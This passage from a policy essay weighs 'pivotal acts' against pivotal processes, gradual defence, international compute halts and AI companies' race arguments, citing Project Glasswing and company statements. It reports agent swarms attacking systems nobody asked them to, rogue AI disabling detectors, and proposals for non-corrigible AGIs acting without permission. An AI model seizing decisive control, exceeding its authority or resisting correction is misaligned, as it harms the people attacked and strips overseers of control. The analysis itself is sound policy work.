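Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race between states is not inevitable. They think superintelligence is so dangerous to its own makers that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration of the trust dilemma, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

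With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will also hold back. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to exceed one half. Either way, a known plan to seize a decisive lead makes restraint less likely, because it gives the other side reason to expect a race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. This depends on governments believing in the danger. A government confident that it could control superintelligence might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma.

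Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking a race. American politicians are encouraging one. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, rivals are not yet going as fast as they can, so a declared plan to take control could still do a lot of damage by pushing them to speed up.

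### Who holds the power afterwards

If the act succeeds and the system does exactly what its owners want, they would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over foreign rivals. Katzke and Futerman note that the owners might be one company, one project leader or one part of the national security establishment, and that this advantage would make a successful coup far more likely.

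People who attempt a coup normally need soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of these can refuse. A system that could do all the work of these people would remove this protection. Katzke and Futerman therefore suggest that a superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

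A system that reliably refused illegal orders would also refuse to carry out a pivotal act such as burning GPUs, because destroying other people's computers is a crime in most places. The developer would have to build in an exception, and whoever could decide when it applied would have much of the power that the safeguard was supposed to limit.

The owners also could not simply give up their power after the act. If they disabled the world's chips and then switched their system off, rivals would rebuild. To prevent this, the owners would have to keep monitoring rivals and remain able to act again, perhaps for decades. Each year, someone inside the group would have another chance to use the system for something else.

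The conditions MIRI set out in 2017, such as trustworthy command, are sensible, but outsiders could not enforce them against anyone who had a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would force the developer to work quickly, in secret and without public input, so the public would have little chance to set conditions beforehand.

None of this defeats the argument for acting if that argument is sound. Most people would rather live under unaccountable rulers than die, and a rival that won with an obedient system would have the same power. But it affects who should act and how. An elected government with working courts would be a safer owner than a company. Requiring several institutions to approve each use would be safer still, though it would make the act slower and harder to keep secret.

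### What the defenders say

In the comments on Critch's post, one defender of pivotal acts welcomed his idea of a pivotal process but objected to the suggestion that people should shun the concept of a pivotal act or those who think humanity needs one. The commenter argued that a community that treats the subject as taboo will be unprepared if a pivotal act turns out to be the only way to survive. On this view, even someone who thinks pivotal acts are probably unnecessary should promote gentler methods and reduce the stigma, so that humanity can survive in more possible futures.

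The same defender guessed that many people who believe in pivotal acts keep quiet because they expect a hostile reaction. A project might then improvise a plan at the last minute, even though it could have spent decades developing one. The defender wanted researchers to work through scenarios, assign probabilities, and compare main plans with fallbacks.

This is a strong argument against banning discussion, but Critch is mainly concerned with institutions that intend to act. A university researcher who studies what a pivotal act would require doesn't threaten anyone's data centre. A critic in the same exchange added that the stigma depends on the audience. On the forum LessWrong, where many people accept that drastic acts are necessary, readers tend to dismiss gentler proposals as too optimistic.

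The defender also applied the two meanings of "safer" from the COVID-19 example to Critch's proposal. The defender thought giving up pivotal acts was much less likely to make the world safer than to make the developer safer.

The distinction is correct, but it does not fully answer Critch, who is also talking about the overall outcome. He thinks the intention makes other laboratories more frightened and more reckless. Comparing the two positions would require weighing the disasters that a successful act would prevent against the extra disasters that the plan would provoke. Someone who is nearly certain that rivals will destroy the world anyway will think the plan provokes few extra disasters, because the risk can hardly rise further.

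Another possible reply is to choose a less frightening act. A commenter preferred having thousands of emulated copies of the best thinkers track AI progress worldwide, so that they could intervene against particular projects without mass destruction of property. Rivals would probably fear this less than losing all their chips. But they would still face a group that could watch everyone and stop whatever it disliked, which is what Christiano thinks states would find threatening.

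Critch gave the example of an "AI immune system", in which devices around the world physically shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. In reply, Yudkowsky asked who would control it, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence its builders would use against countries that refused it. He said he used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are, and that proposals sound less scary when people leave them vague.

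This is a fair criticism of Critch's example, which would need a lot of coercion if some countries did not want to join. It also shows why candour is useful, because people can only object to a plan's details if they know them. Yudkowsky himself is only partly candid, since he has not named the act he would actually choose.

A developer that announces its plan frightens its rivals, but hiding the plan shuts out outsiders who might find a fatal mistake, and would make the developer look even more threatening if the plan leaked. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more precautions when they know less about each other's capabilities, but warned that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. A developer could keep its technical progress private and still be open about what it would never do without a government's permission, as long as it let outsiders check.

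Independent researchers and governments could also study pivotal acts in public without committing any AI project to carry one out. This would provide much of the careful thought the defenders want while giving rivals less to fear. An AI company would find this harder, because its rivals could not easily tell whether it was studying pivotal acts or preparing to carry one out.

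## Can the world be made safe without one decisive act?

Critch objects to one institution forcing a drastic change on the world, but he agrees that the world needs to change course. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he uses "pivotal outcome" to mean a change that puts humanity on a much safer path, whether one institution imposes it (a pivotal act) or many states and companies each carry out part of it (a pivotal process).

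Christiano puts more hope in gradual defence through many modest improvements in security and safety research. Others, including MIRI, want governments to agree to halt or slow AI development.

| Approach | AI it needs | Who must agree | Time | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pivotal process, such as an "AI immune system" | Software that reliably recognises rogue AI, which nobody has | Most countries with large computing sites | Probably years | Countries refuse, or a rogue AI disables the system |
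| Gradual defence | AI that speeds up research and repairs, which partly exists | Nobody at first, but many people must install the repairs | Continuous work | Dangerous AI improves faster than the defences |
| Halt or slowdown | Nothing beyond today's AI | The United States and China, then nearly everyone else | A decade or more | Talks fail, someone cheats, or training becomes too cheap to monitor |

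### An immune system against rogue AI

In Critch's example, the devices would shut down rogue AI by emitting electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that can destroy electronics. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would also become much more secure. Some states and companies could design the emitters while others installed them in their own territory.

Critch thinks a shared effort would be safer than a pivotal act because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because no single institution would seem about to take control. He does not predict that it would succeed. He also leaves open whether it would be enough to make the world safe, because he is mainly interested in how people could build it.

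Yudkowsky pointed to the surveillance and coercion behind this vague description. He also asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman systems had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could hack it, even through hardware faults. If so, the process would depend on the same kind of unverified system that a pivotal act does.

He asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. Critch had proposed nothing like that, but he had not explained what would happen to a country that refused to join. If the system needs 20 countries and each has an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance that all 20 join is 12%.

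Other commenters debated whether the immune system could resist a clever AI. One pointed out that people can already build devices that are effectively impossible to hack. Such a device runs fixed code on specialised hardware, has almost no outside connections, and can use several computers that check each other's results. Another replied that software for detecting rogue AI could not be so simple. It would have to process huge amounts of data from untrusted machines, and its makers would have to keep updating it. A rogue AI could suppress the alarm until it had disabled the emitters or moved to computers outside their range.

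This seems a serious problem for the detector, even if the emitters are simple. False alarms would be another problem. If the network monitored a million computing sites, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per day of setting off a false alarm, the network would attack about one innocent site every day. One commenter thought that non-nuclear pulse devices still rely on explosives, so using one across a border might look like a missile attack.

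The two halves of Critch's example need very different amounts of agreement. Better security protects whoever installs it, so countries and companies can start without waiting for each other. The emitters protect the world only if they cover every place where a rogue AI might run.

### Many small reductions in risk

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that AI can greatly reduce the danger without any particular act being pivotal. Aligned systems could advance alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the risk. They could also consume the "free energy" that a rogue AI might otherwise use to grow explosively, which could include badly secured computers to hijack or easy ways to make money. If aligned systems have already secured the computers and taken the profits, a rogue AI of similar ability has less to exploit.

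Small improvements can add up. Ten measures that each cut the yearly risk of catastrophe by 20% would together cut it by 89%, though none would look pivotal alone. But the measures have to come quickly. If the yearly risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the total risk over all future years is about 19%. If it halves every five years instead, the total is about 55%.

Christiano is not confident that people will respond well to demonstrations. He expects no strong consensus about catastrophic AI until it already poses a meaningful risk each year, and thinks the world might then respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new, very high-stakes challenge, and the COVID-19 pandemic made him more pessimistic.

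Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more doubtful about defence, arguing that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, the good systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

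Byrnes thinks this may leave only extreme measures. One is to forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. Another is to use friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning people could not reliably correct them or shut them down. Such a system could respond to an attack without waiting for permission, but its makers would have to trust it completely, and defence would then depend on an unverified system too.

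Scher and colleagues at MIRI also expect some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, to be too cheap and too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect a dangerous period first. For example, people may one day secure all critical computer systems, but AI will probably be able to attack them before then.

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two competing feedback loops. In one, AI helps people build more capable AI. In the other, AI helps people make AI safe, and they can use the safer AI for more safety work. Carlsmith wants developers to keep using the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop. He emphasises a "sweet spot", when AI can help greatly with safety but people can still control it.

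Carlsmith's sweet spot requires only that useful AI arrives before uncontrollable AI and that people have time to use it. It does not require a pivotal act, which Yudkowsky says a weak AI could not perform. Suppose the sweet spot covers what used to be two years of progress. If AI advances 1.7 times as fast as before, as the AI Futures Project now estimates, the sweet spot lasts about 14 months. At ten times the old speed, it lasts about ten weeks.

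AI workers can do more in ten weeks than people can, but some experiments, decisions and repairs still take time. Carlsmith thinks that if AI cannot speed up safety work much, the world is probably headed for disaster, at least if alignment is fairly hard and nobody greatly restrains AI development. Slowing development would lengthen the sweet spot, so gradual defence and an international slowdown support each other.

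### What happened when a developer shared its lead

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model unusually good at finding and exploiting software faults. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the programme, called Project Glasswing.

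This is a good real-world example of removing free energy, because a rogue AI cannot exploit a flaw that is already fixed. Anthropic used its lead to protect other people's computers, whereas a developer carrying out a typical pivotal act would use its lead to disable them.

Some partners made quick progress. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

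Repairs to other open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. Maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Review also lagged. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws the company had, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

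Patrick Garrity, a researcher at a security company, gives a harsher account in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's public ledger gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a separate Anthropic count that shows more fixes.

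| What the tally covers | Flaws | Fixed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers by May 22 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All findings on the public ledger on November 2 | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Flaws in 680 open-source projects, as reported on November 30 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The 0.6% figure makes the repairs look slower than they were, because it includes many candidates nobody had reviewed. The ledger may also miss some fixes, since Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger listed as fixed. None of these tallies includes everything the partners repaired in their own software. But even by the better figures, most of the reported open-source flaws were still unrepaired.

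It is also unclear how dangerous the flaws were. Garrity found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442. Maintainers of the widely used program curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor, and the other nine were still pending. Attackers may have used so few flaws because most were not very useful to them, or because people repaired them in time.

Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was brief. Four weeks after the launch, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was ever better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, Anthropic had even less of a lead to share.

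In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. Publishing a fix can help attackers, since by October Z.ai's open model could already turn Firefox's fixes into working attacks.

Other people are finding the same flaws. The number of findings marked as duplicates on Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw's details, but *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that AI has made others more likely to find a flaw during the wait.

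Glasswing gives some support to both Christiano and his critics. A developer shared a lead without needing its rivals' permission, and organisations that could repair their own code benefited quickly. But if the lead is four weeks and an average repair takes two, only two weeks remain for finding the flaw, reporting it and getting everyone to install the fix. Better security also wouldn't stop a rival from building a lethal AI, so Glasswing does not meet Yudkowsky's standard for a pivotal act.

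### An agreement to halt or slow down

An international halt does not require advanced AI, but it requires much more political agreement than gradual defence. An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues later made a more detailed proposal, which would keep the halt in force for as long as necessary, possibly decades.

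They want the United States and China to lead the halt, because one by only a few countries would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most other countries to join once they understand the danger, and would encourage them with access to AI infrastructure and the threat of sanctions.

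The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no approval. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the agreement would ban training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors would track chips from the factory and search for existing ones using information from intelligence agencies, power records and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A secret cluster of that size could still break the rules, but if each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, it would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

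Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, 16 chips could do what 432 could do at the start, so inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than one to maintain the same protection. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, provided about two years' worth of progress by itself.

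Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because proving that no one is working on a better algorithm is much harder than counting chips.

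The halt also has to start early enough. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed that it begin before anyone trains a system that can automate AI research. METR has since found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed an early warning threshold for such automation in mid-July 2026. If models that can automate AI research already exist, governments would have to control how people use them as well as what people train, which would require more invasive inspections.

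Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet want such an agreement, so they suggest building up to it in stages. They also acknowledge that it could fail after it begins. If leaders suspected that another country had a secret project, they might be tempted to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

A slowdown would let AI development continue under supervision. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends one, called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China together delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, explain that people would use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread the technology's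 power widely and keep the process reversible. The economy would still roughly double every year.

Governments might find Plan A easier to accept than a full halt because they would give up less. But inspectors would have to judge how fast AI was improving, which is harder than checking that nobody has started a large training run. A country that broke the agreement near its end would also have much less work left before reaching superintelligence.

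Lifland, who works on the same project, wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks this would buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate either Plan A or the agreement by Scher and colleagues, which he calls Plan S. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, he would fall back on Plan B. The United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down.

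Plan B brings back much of the pressure behind pivotal acts. If the United States has a seven-month lead and cannot delay China, it has only seven months to spend on safety. If it uses sabotage to gain more time, it risks retaliation.

### When governments use force

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. If those failed, Scher and colleagues would allow countries to use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. A country that lets inspectors into its data centres under a treaty has agreed to the restriction, but if the coalition disables the data centres of a country that refused to sign, it imposes the restriction without consent, as a developer carrying out a pivotal act would do to its rivals.

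If the coalition can keep up enforcement for as long as necessary, that enforcement counts as a pivotal act under Yudkowsky's definition, even without AI. Governments would use the police, inspectors and armed forces they already have. The argument for deploying an unverified system depends on the claim that these means are not enough.

Using governments instead of a superhuman system removes the most immediate danger, that the system itself turns on everyone. The chance that the act causes a catastrophe, in the earlier formula, is then mainly the risk of war. Suppose the default risk is 10%, and an enforced halt has a 30% chance of ending the danger and a 1% chance of starting a catastrophic war. The halt is then 30 times as likely to succeed as to cause a catastrophe, and it reduces the overall risk if that ratio is above nine.

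The risk of war would be far higher if the coalition attacked a country with nuclear weapons. This is another reason to include both the United States and China, though other nuclear powers could still refuse to join. Enforcement could also give governments tools for repression, since they would be tracking chips and watching researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

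An unverified system could still become a danger later. Governments might use increasingly powerful AI to search for violations and come to depend on it. If they eventually lift the restrictions, someone will still have to run a superhuman system for the first time. Before that, Scher and colleagues would want researchers to have had years of success in solving alignment problems and to agree widely that their methods work. Researchers would then be much better prepared for the first critical try, but nobody could rehearse it completely.

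### What would have to be true for all three to fail

For gradual defence to fail, dangerous AI would have to keep improving faster than people could use AI to make the world safer, and at least one attack would have to do irreversible damage before anyone could learn from it. A pivotal process would fail if important countries refused to take part, or if a rogue AI could reliably avoid or disable whatever the participants built. A halt or slowdown would fail if the great powers would not agree even after strong evidence of danger, if they could not stop others, or if dangerous AI became so cheap to build that no one could monitor it.

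If three approaches each had an independent 80% chance of failing, there would be almost an even chance that at least one succeeded. The failures are probably not independent, though, because very fast progress would leave less time for repairs, negotiations and inspections alike. But partial success in one approach could help another, for example if better security gave governments another year to reach an agreement.

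Some conditions that would defeat these alternatives would also make a pivotal act harder. If people could build lethal AI on ordinary computers, burning the world's specialised AI chips would not stop them, so the developer's system would have to watch or destroy ordinary computers everywhere, probably for decades. If attack is much easier than defence, a surviving rival could attack the developer.

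The case for a pivotal act is therefore strongest when dangerous AI still requires scarce chips, so governments could stop it but will not. The developer would have to know that governments would keep refusing even after seeing its evidence. It would also need good reason to think that deploying its own unverified system was less dangerous than waiting for governments to change their minds.

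## How much of this reasoning appears in AI companies' case for building?

No leading AI company has publicly proposed disabling its rivals' computers. But several companies defend their work with a milder form of the pivotal-act argument, which combines four claims:

1. Someone will build powerful AI anyway.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. A careful developer should therefore be at the front.
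4. That developer, or its country, should use the lead to constrain or outmatch others.

A company can accept some of these and reject others. For example, it might think powerful AI is inevitable but want many developers to reach it together.

### What the companies have written

OpenAI set out its principles in a Charter in 2018. A newer account comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*.

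Anthropic has written much more. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI should train powerful models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added geopolitical reasons in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In May 2026 the company published *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) then called for slower progress.

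| Document | Someone will build it anyway | It matters who is first | A careful developer should be at the front | Use the lead to constrain or outmatch others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Charter | Not stated | Partly: OpenAI would help a careful rival finish first | Yes: OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge" | Not stated |
| Altman, *Our principles* | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No: he opposes concentrated power |
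| Anthropic, *Core views* | Partly: rapid progress will probably continue | Not stated | Yes: safety research needs frontier models | Not stated |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Yes: market forces drive it | Yes: democracies need the upper hand | Only for democracies as a group | Yes: military superiority and a lasting advantage |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Yes: others would build it "nearly as fast" | Yes: no authoritarian state should get there first | Only for democracies as a group | Yes: deny autocracies chips and contain them |
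| Anthropic, *2028* | Partly: transformative AI should arrive by 2028 | Yes: the first builders shape the rules | Only for the United States and its allies | Yes: gain leverage over Beijing |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Yes: abstaining can hand AI to authoritarian powers | Yes | Yes: show that a careful company can succeed | Partly: slow down, but keep the American lead |
| Amodei, *Part 2* | Yes: a halt is "infeasible" | Yes: authoritarian states must not be first | Yes: a leader can pull others up with more force | Partly: set an example, and keep chips from China |

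Anthropic's early case for building AI was about research. Amodei's essays later introduced the idea of using a lead against someone else, which they apply to countries rather than companies. OpenAI's two statements contain much less of this reasoning.

Other developers have given shorter explanations of why they are building AI. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google announced new principles for Google in February 2025, they wrote that democracies should lead in AI development. The new principles no longer ruled out work on weapons.

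Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in his 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that closing models would not keep them from China. He thought openness would give the United States and its allies a more lasting advantage. This is an unusual way to use a lead, since anyone can download the models.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It planned only one product, a safe superintelligence. Of all these companies, it most resembles the developer in a pivotal-act plan, because it meant to go straight to a superhuman system. But its launch statement contains no plan for dealing with rivals.

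### "If it's going to happen anyway"

The milder argument is older than OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway," it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the email to show what the founders originally intended.

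OpenAI began later that year. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever later left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Each group of founders could believe they were adding a more careful developer to a race that would happen anyway, but they were also adding a competitor.

Amodei gives the most detailed version of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that one company's refusal to build powerful AI would hardly delay it, because the recipe is so simple that competitors would soon build it instead. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to convince them to stop. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that restraint by the leaders only delays the deadline.

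The claim is most convincing when applied to a single company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would keep going. But if the others are nearly as fast, any one company's lead is short, which leaves that company little time to be careful.

This argument is less convincing when applied to all the companies together. Suppose five companies each continue only because they expect the other four to continue. All five forecasts come true, even though a binding agreement might have stopped all five companies. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, criticises the international version of this reasoning. He has also described a camp within the AI safety community whose members argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own side had better build it.

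Amodei has changed his mind about how much restraint is possible. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" and hoped only for a slight moderation. By September he wanted companies to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

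Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with him within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Agreeing in public is easy, but it is some evidence against the idea that no other company would ever accept a slowdown. It also suggests that what looks inevitable depends partly on what the leading companies ask for.

China is the harder case. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". In November, Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland, who would rather pause and negotiate, notes that Amodei's second pacing essay hardly mentions international coordination. Amodei seems to assume that a slowdown in the United States could make the risk very small.

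### Why should a careful company be at the front?

In *Core views*, Anthropic gives four reasons for doing safety research on the most capable models:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

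These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but they do not show that the researchers' employer has to lead. Anthropic answers part of this objection in a footnote, saying that researchers need more access than an ordinary customer gets because they have to be able to retrain a model and look inside it. But a law could require every developer to give outsiders that access. Amodei has himself proposed a step toward this, in which "embedded evaluators" would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's.

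In 2023, Anthropic was also wary of leading. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once its lead over the best public models had narrowed.

The case for leading comes from what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", the idea that a careful company can make its competitors more careful without having authority over them. It publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. It also attracts good staff, which puts pressure on the companies they turn down. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they rejected why. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

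In November, Amodei denied that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Such a rush would follow the same reasoning as a pivotal-act plan, but without the pivotal act. But later in the same essay, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The two statements are consistent, because the denial concerns companies and the warning concerns governments. Amodei does not claim that Anthropic must finish before OpenAI, but he does want developers in democracies, including Anthropic, to finish before those in autocracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wants democracies to build more carefully while still going "fast enough to comfortably beat the autocracies".

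Amodei also acknowledges a tension within the Race to the Top. The leading company can pull others up with more force, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is harsher. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad bargain because Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent.

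The argument depends on whether a careful new developer reduces the other developers' risk by more than it adds. Suppose five developers each have a 10% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and a sixth, more careful one has a 2% risk. The newcomer adds two percentage points to the combined yearly risk, so it has to lower each of the others' risk by only 0.4 points, from 10% to 9.6%, to offset its own. That seems achievable. But if the extra competition makes the other five hurry and adds one point to each of their risks, the newcomer's good example has to lower each by 1.4 points, from 11% to 9.6%.

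Amodei's story about recruits is evidence that other companies copy some practices, but it doesn't show how much safer those practices make them, or how much faster they now move because Anthropic is ahead.

Some critics think Anthropic's position has changed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only second-best models. It argues that people should treat Anthropic as a normal AI company racing to improve its products. The documents do show a change of emphasis. In 2023 Anthropic argued that it should not be far behind the frontier, and by 2026 Amodei was describing the advantages of leading.

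### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI also wants to be at the front of AI development. Its Charter says that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence AGI's effect on society. But the Charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, and a typical trigger might be that the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

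This is the clearest alternative to a pivotal act in any of these documents, because the second-placed developer gives up the race voluntarily. A promise like this could make a race safer if rivals believed it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut their precautions partly because they dislike a rival winning, so a team that would be glad to see a careful rival win has less reason to cut them.

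The promise has two weaknesses. OpenAI decides which projects count as careful, and it is unlikely to think that a competitor is both more careful and closer to success. It is also unclear which company should stop when several are close together. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, the field may already be near the point that triggers the promise, but OpenAI and Anthropic could each argue that the other should stop.

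The promise has also become less prominent. It was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain's *November update* lists it among the commitments at stake in the company's restructuring, but Altman does not repeat it in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This cooperation is broader, but it does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. He also writes that no AI company can ensure a good future alone, and that he would rather spread power widely than leave it to a few companies that control superintelligence.

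### A lasting advantage for democracies

*Machines of Loving Grace* contains the strongest statement about using a lead. Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, which he calls an "entente strategy", a term from a RAND Corporation paper. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.

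It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Amodei hopes the democracies could "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

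Bostrom used the same verb ten years earlier, when he described a front-runner with the chance to "parlay its lead into permanent control". The entente would be gentler, since it would use trade as well as force and not disable anyone's computers. But it has a similar aim, which is to get rivals to stop competing.

Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he wants to be sure no authoritarian country is the first to have AI that designs its own successors, because such AI could give the leader a runaway advantage. He is also not sure that nuclear weapons would deter a country with powerful AI, by which he means a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields that its owner could run as millions of copies. Such a system might find submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect launches.

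His remedy begins with keeping the best chips from autocracies. This would slow their progress for a few years, and democracies could use the extra time to build more carefully. Anthropic's paper *2028* estimates that tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a close race would make companies on both sides skip precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. A large lead would also give the United States leverage to obtain China's cooperation.

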